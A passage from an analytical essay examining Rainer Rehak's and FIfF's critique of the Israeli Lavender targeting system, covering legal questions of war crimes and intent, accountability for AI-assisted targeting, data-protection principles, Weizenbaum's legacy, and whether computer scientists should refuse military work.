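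Some of the strikes that Abraham's sources describe may well have been war crimes, but a court would need evidence in each case of who was in the house, what the officer knew, and what the target did for Hamas. The claim about configuration is in one way easier to establish, because Article 57 binds the people who plan attacks, and a commander who sets the rules for thousands of strikes is planning them, even if others carry them out. If the sources are right, the procedure probably broke the duty of precaution on a large scale. The summary reports that Rehak went further and classed the "statistical automation of killing" as clearly criminal. To establish that, he would have to show what particular people knew and intended.

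Calling the use of such a system a war crime may distract from the stronger case. In a paper summarised by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Janina Dill and Tom Dannenbaum argue that focusing too much on whether acts amount to war crimes weakens the law's power to restrain an ongoing war. They consider Israel in violation of humanitarian law and conclude that other countries should suspend material help such as arms sales. Rehak's points about thresholds, homes and bombs would support that conclusion without proof of anyone's intent.

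FIfF's demand for a new crime raises other problems. A May 2024 headline on the German news site netzpolitik.org gave Rehak's version of the demand, that the use of such systems "must be classed as a war crime". Yet attacking a fighter is lawful today. Suppose an army spends weeks confirming the identity of a Hamas commander, uses software to sort the drone footage, waits until he is alone in a car and kills only him. Read literally, the demand would make this strike a crime, even though it would remain lawful if analysts had sorted the footage by hand. A new crime also could not cover acts committed in 2023, because criminal law does not apply retroactively.

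States have sometimes banned a whole class of weapon, such as anti-personnel mines, because they did not trust armies to use it carefully, and FIfF could argue that scoring people should be banned for the same reason. But it would do better to propose a narrower crime, such as attacking people because of a statistical score without verifying each target. That would cover what Abraham's sources describe but not the strike on the car.

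### From accepted errors to an "actual goal"

Rehak's account of the army's motives has become harsher. In their 2024 position paper, FIfF and its partners emphasized error, writing that the fatal mistakes were the same as 15 years earlier despite great advances in technology. But their German text already made a stronger charge, that parts of the army had "billigend in Kauf genommen" a high number of civilian deaths. German criminal lawyers use this phrase for conditional intent, where someone foresees a harm and accepts it. The Berliner Gazette translation says only that parts of the army "would accept" such a number, which loses the legal overtone.

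In an abstract for a Berlin conference in October 2024, Christian Heck and Rehak wrote that Israeli decision-makers had deemed the 10 percent error rate acceptable. They proposed the image of a "dirty bomb" so that people would ask about responsibility higher up the military hierarchy. In December 2025, Rehak still posed war crimes as a question in the title of his talk at the hacker congress 39C3, "Programmierte Kriegsverbrechen?" ("Programmed war crimes?"). According to the summary of his May 2026 talk, he asked whether some of the attacks must be described as state terror, because destroying whole buildings puts families and neighbourhoods under pressure. He went further in the announcement of his June talk, writing that the notion of AI-enabled targeted killing conceals the systems' actual goal, "producing civilian harm".

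The evidence on Lavender mostly suggests that the army accepted civilian deaths rather than sought them. The sources said it attacked homes because that was convenient and used unguided bombs because they were cheaper. An army that wanted as many civilian deaths as possible would probably not have spared junior targets in high-rise buildings to save an expensive bomb, or lowered its limit on civilian deaths per strike to five for a time. One could argue that the limits were meant to make the bombing look lawful, but that would need separate evidence.

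Such evidence might be an order, a message between commanders, or a pattern of bombing men in crowded houses when the army could have hit them alone just as easily. *International Law in Gaza*, an article on belligerent intent, cites experts who think the death toll far exceeds what one would expect of contemporary military action, but the toll cannot settle the matter because extreme indifference would also produce a high one. In an earlier investigation, from November 2023, intelligence sources told Abraham that the army bombed high-rises and public buildings as "power targets", partly so that shocked civilians would put pressure on Hamas. If true, this is stronger evidence of a purpose to harm or frighten civilians, but it concerns the choice of buildings and not Lavender's list of people.

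Rehak needs to prove purpose to support the charge of state terror, because the war crime of terrorising civilians requires that spreading terror was the main aim. He could show that the strikes were disproportionate or the checks inadequate without proving purpose. By claiming that harm was the goal, he makes a fairly strong case depend on its least certain part.

### Human or machine

Rehak considers it a distraction to ask whether the human or the machine decides. According to the summary, he said that debates about "black-box AI" draw attention away from politicians, military leaders and the companies involved, who remain responsible even when they use a complicated program. He therefore calls AI a "moral red herring", and in the announcement he places this among other vague stories about AI that derail useful debate. His essay "AI Narrative Breakdown", printed in FIfF's journal FIfF-Kommunikation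 (*KI, Arbeit, Bildung, Frieden*, 2025), argues more generally that people speak of AI as though it had agency and made neutral decisions, when it is a tool that other people direct for their own purposes.

Wiese and Langer reach the same conclusion on legal grounds. They deny that there is a "responsibility gap" and find human duties at each stage. Engineers must choose the training data carefully, so including civil defence workers as examples of Hamas operatives may matter legally. Commanders must supervise the process, and the officer who approves a strike must verify the target. They argue that officials cannot escape responsibility by claiming a lack of control when they failed to exercise the control they had.

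Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, see an "accountability chasm" instead. They argue that these programs behave unpredictably and that human approval is often nominal, which makes a guilty state of mind hard to prove. They want courts to treat the program as a commander's "digital subordinate", so that commanders answer for it much as they do for their troops. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders. They propose a form of accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

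The two positions are closer than they sound. Scharf and Bazzy do not think the law needs entirely new rules either, and Wiese and Langer write largely about states, which must pay compensation for what their forces do whether or not anyone can prove a soldier's intent. A gap in responsibility can arise only for individuals. The engineer did not order the attack, the officer trusted the list, and the commander never saw the name, so each can blame somebody else. The "digital subordinate" is an awkward remedy because commanders are liable for subordinates who commit crimes and whom they can punish, and software can neither commit crimes nor be punished. The remedy also treats the program as an agent again, which Rehak rightly objects to. It would be simpler to try the commander for personally approving the list without checks.

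Who made that decision therefore matters. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI systems and authoritarianism, describes analysts who deliberately bypassed safeguards to meet performance standards. In Abraham's account, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the list, which shifts most of the blame from the analysts to whoever gave that approval.

Companies are further from the attack. The summary of Rehak's talk lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Palantir among the firms that provide the cloud services, data platforms and AI components the system depends on. The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies, so a prosecutor would have to connect an executive's help to a crime and show at least that the executive knew what the army intended. Renting out general-purpose storage would be much weaker evidence of that knowledge than tuning a targeting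 program. Rehak is right that firms can share moral responsibility, but their criminal liability depends on details he would have to establish for each firm.

### The case for using AI lawfully

Defenders of such systems can accept almost everything above about responsibility and still reject a ban. If analysts properly verify each target, as the Israeli military says they do, Lavender only helps them decide which files to open. Andersin concludes that facial recognition can improve identification and help an army follow the law, though its reliability varies with conditions on the ground. She asks for commanders who understand the technology and for enough time to check its output. She also stresses that the reports about Lavender are hard to verify.

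AI might also protect civilians directly. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on responsibility in teams of humans and machines, cites a Center for Naval Analyses study of more than 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. The analysts sorted the causes into 12 pathways, some involving mistaken identity and the rest collateral damage, and proposed four uses of AI to reduce the harm. One is a program that warns planners when civilians have moved into the area since the last intelligence report. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict also thinks AI could improve armies' record on civilian harm, provided that humans remain accountable.

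An article in Lawfare even agrees with Rehak that AI is the wrong thing to argue about. After an American strike killed at least 175 people at an Iranian elementary school, some people speculated that Claude Gov, a model that Anthropic built for defence work, was partly to blame. The article instead blames the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets. But it concludes that the military should use AI responsibly to reduce civilian harm and already has the tools to do so.

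Rehak replies that the promise of precision is part of the problem. According to the summary of his talk, precision in the data hides how crude the violence is, and the promise of precision reassures soldiers and decision-makers as well as the public. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the American military academy West Point, similarly warns that terms such as "precision targeting" make violence seem normal.

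This is a good answer to anyone who defends Lavender as precise, but it doesn't apply to a program that looks for civilians. If a targeting program wrongly marks a man as a militant, he and his family may die, whereas if a warning program wrongly reports a family in a building, the army delays a strike. A warning program could still do harm if planners treated the lack of a warning as proof that a house was empty, so they would have to keep checking by other means.

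## What does Rehak ask of computer scientists?

Rehak wants computer scientists to speak out about military AI even if they have never worked on a weapon. He made the case in an hour-long talk in Hamburg on 29 December 2025 at 39C3, the annual congress of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club. He discussed Lavender and the tracking program "Where's Daddy?", as well as Gospel, which assesses buildings, and an experimental system that uses large language models to find militarily relevant messages in Palestinian communications.

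He explains why in the abstract in the programme of the Chaos Computer Club's *39th Chaos Communications Congress* (2025). He says IT professionals understand these systems, so they can point out when one does more than politicians and the public assume, or something else entirely. For instance, the Israeli military calls Lavender a database, but a computer scientist can explain that once a program scores the people in a database, those scores are predictions.

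Rehak suggests that people need this technical knowledge to raise the problem at all, which goes a little too far. A journalist and six intelligence officers revealed Lavender, and legal scholars identified many of its legal faults. Technical training helps more with interpreting what others uncover, such as noticing that an accuracy rate measured at one threshold does not apply at a lower one.

Rehak's own community had been slow to take up the subject. After an earlier congress, a group of attendees complained in Chaos Computer Club's *Let's talk about the not talking about Gaza* that almost no talks had covered the technological side of the war. They named Rehak's talk on Lavender as an exception.

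### Four possible duties

Computer scientists have a duty to explain even if they bear no guilt for the killing. Rehak holds politicians, military leaders and companies responsible for it, and FIfF-Kommunikation wrote in June 2024 that those who use such weapons must always answer for the bystanders they kill. A programmer at an insurance company has no part in the killing, but can still explain to a newspaper what a 10 percent error rate means for a list of 37,000 people.

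Rehak also wants experts to expose how armies configure these systems. According to the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, he concluded his May 2026 talk by saying that the task is to make the system's architecture and settings visible, uncover attempts to shift responsibility, and say clearly that the system violates human rights. This asks much more of people than explaining the technology does, because usually only insiders know the settings, and a soldier who reveals them may go to prison. Rehak's 39C3 talk drew on whistleblowers from the Israeli military, employees of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and leaked internal documents.

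FIfF has honoured people who take such risks. In 2022 it created a prize for peace and social responsibility and gave it to Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, as FIfF-Kommunikation (2022) reports. FIfF-Kommunikation (2023) printed the speech Rehak gave in Assange's honour.

In the discussion after the May talk, participants raised the options of refusing to work on such systems and pressing the companies behind them. They asked what leverage data-protection specialists, IT employees, consultants and researchers have, and their answers ranged from critically modelling data processing to refusal. They also asked what leverage anyone has over private suppliers of data and cloud services. The Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz does not attribute either demand to Rehak. In the abstract of his 39C3 talk, he had promised to end with "options for action" but did not name them.

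At the same congress, Rehak helped run a workshop on data centres owned by local communities, with examples from Belgium, Mexico and Germany. The description on 39C3's website does not mention war, but members of a cooperative that owns a data centre could vote on whether to accept a military customer, which employees of Amazon or Microsoft cannot do.

### Weizenbaum's influence

The call for refusal goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it as though it understood them. Christian Heck, who has worked with Rehak on Lavender, treats this "ELIZA effect" as another name for automation bias in an article for the Academy of Media Arts Cologne (KHM, 2025). The two are better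 kept apart, since an officer can defer to Lavender's score without believing that the program understands anything.

Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* is closer to Rehak's subject. In it he wrote that officers in Vietnam had in effect let computers whose workings they did not understand choose which hamlets to bomb. He argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, especially those requiring judgment and compassion, even if computers can perform them. In a 1986 essay, "Not Without Us", he told his colleagues that the arms race could not continue without their cooperation, and urged them to withhold it.

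FIfF names all its prizes after Weizenbaum, and Rehak works at an institute named after him. FIfF and its partners opened their 2024 position paper with a passage in which Weizenbaum describes people, things and events turning into "programmable data" until only graphs and columns of numbers remain.

Rehak's case against Lavender nevertheless differs from Weizenbaum's. Rehak mostly criticises errors, movable thresholds, hasty checks and accepted civilian deaths, problems that an army could in principle reduce. Weizenbaum's objection would remain even if the program never marked the wrong man. That makes it a better argument for an outright ban, but harder to defend to someone who thinks a more accurate program would save lives.

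### Data protection as a method

Rehak's own contribution is to examine the war with tools from data protection, the field of his doctoral thesis. IT security specialists usually protect an organisation's data from outsiders, whereas data protection specialists ask what the organisation itself can do to people with those data, so they have to examine the whole procedure, including the staff and their orders. According to the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, Rehak compared Lavender with four principles.

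- **Purpose limitation** means using data only for a defined purpose. When officers lowered the threshold because they were short of targets, the purpose shifted from identifying militants to filling a quota.
- **Data minimisation** means collecting no more than the purpose requires. Israel reportedly collects data on almost everyone in Gaza.
- **Transparency** means that people can find out how an organisation processes their data. Nobody in Gaza can look up his or her score.
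- **Intervenability** means that somebody can correct or stop the process. A man who has inherited a militant's phone cannot correct the record, and an officer with 20 seconds per name can hardly do it for him.

Rehak had used the last two principles in 2020 against the bill on family benefits. The method works for both cases because it doesn't depend on whether the software contains AI. It also reveals decisions that an audit of the classifier alone would miss, such as the choice of bomb and the permitted number of civilian deaths.

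The principles cannot apply to war unchanged. No army will tell enemy fighters that they are on a target list, so transparency would have to mean something else, perhaps letting an independent inspector read a log of every threshold change. Participants in the May discussion suggested working through the goals of data protection for military procedures and ranking them. A ranking would be necessary because the goals can conflict. Collecting data on who lives in a building intrudes on the residents' privacy, but planners could also learn from the data that a family is at home.

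The Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz concluded that data-protection practice based on human rights must reject such targeting systems altogether. The method alone does not justify that conclusion, because an army could meet many of the objections by fixing its threshold, keeping records and giving analysts an hour per name, and still score a whole population. Rejecting that too requires an argument like Weizenbaum's.

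### What collective action has achieved

On 1 November 2021, researchers in AI and computer science, led mainly by a group at the University of Oxford, appealed to the three parties then negotiating a German coalition. They asked them to stop the arming of drones and to work for a ban on armed drones and autonomous weapons. Their most technical argument was that a software update alone could make any modern armed drone fully autonomous, and that nobody could prove the change had been made. The claim about updates is probably exaggerated, since some drones would also need better sensors or onboard computers. The point about proof is a good example of what computer scientists can add to the debate, because an inspector who can count missiles still cannot tell from the outside which program will fire them.

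FIfF-Kommunikation introduced the appeal by saying it would hopefully do some good. The appeal failed in its main aim, as the parties agreed about three weeks later to allow armed drones. In April 2022 the Bundestag's budget committee released the money for the Heron TP's missiles. The coalition did reject weapons entirely beyond human control, but the researchers had noted that the previous government already supported a ban on those.

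FIfF also supports civil clauses (Zivilklauseln), by which universities commit themselves to research for civilian purposes only. The senate of the Cologne academy adopted one on 19 December 2024. Heck (2025), who works at the academy, wrote an article about the clause, and its introduction calls the clause a clear and remarkable position at a time when digital technologies increasingly serve both civilian and military ends. The clause also went against the political trend, since North Rhine-Westphalia, the academy's home state, had dropped its legal requirement for such clauses in 2019 and Bavaria had banned them in 2024.

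An art and media academy probably had little military research to give up, so the clause's immediate effect is likely to be small. It could matter more in borderline cases, such as when an arms company offers to fund work on image recognition. But it does not bind graduates and cannot stop an army from using the academy's published research.

Employees of technology companies have had more direct influence. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, including Palantir. Google dropped its promise in February 2025, so employees who wrote to the company about military AI in April 2026 could no longer appeal to it.

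### Dual use and replaceable engineers

The strongest objection to refusal is that engineers often don't know what they are helping to build. FIfF and its partners acknowledge in the position paper that a system's purpose is often decided outside its development. The same database can hold hospital records or intercepted phone calls, and a programmer who makes it faster helps with both uses. Programmers who refused to work on anything an army might use would have to give up most of computing, including encryption and the web browser. According to FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026), FIfF asked at its Vienna conference in November 2025 which work in computing is still defensible. Nobody can answer that for general-purpose software from the code alone.

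How much engineers can know about the use of their work depends on their job. Someone who maintains general cloud storage may not know who the customers are. An engineer who helps a military intelligence unit move its data into that storage knows the customer and roughly how much data there is. An engineer who chooses the training examples for a targeting program also knows the purpose. The case for refusal gets stronger at each step, and only the last engineer can notice that the examples include civil defence workers.

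Companies can find out more than individual engineers. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated again and in September cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Employees had been protesting for months, but the press report seems to have been decisive. This supports Rehak's emphasis on exposure, since the protesters' demands became much harder to dismiss once journalists had published evidence.

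Developers can take some precautions without knowing how their work will be used. Participants in the May discussion recalled that the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers to identify Jews. The Dutch officials who had built those registers in peacetime could not have foreseen this, but they could have left out people's religion. Data minimisation requires the same kind of restraint from developers, and it is easier to practise than refusing every job with a possible military use.

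Even an engineer who knows the purpose may ask whether refusing changes anything if somebody else does the work. That depends on how quickly the employer can find a replacement. A company can replace one web developer within weeks, but if most of the people who understand a particular model leave together, the project may stall for months. Judging by Maven, military work can move elsewhere when a whole company refuses it. The Israeli unit seems to have moved its recordings out of Microsoft's cloud soon after the press report. A person may still have good reason not to take part in something wrong, even if refusing does not prevent it.

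Refusing to work with a military AI system can also make it harder to expose. If everyone with scruples had declined to work with Lavender, Abraham would have had no sources, and Rehak would have had little to analyse. The people left working with it might also have been less likely to object to a bad training set or a lowered threshold. Still, anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job can claim to be doing good from the inside. That claim is credible only if they object, keep a record, and are prepared to leave or go public when their employer ignores them.
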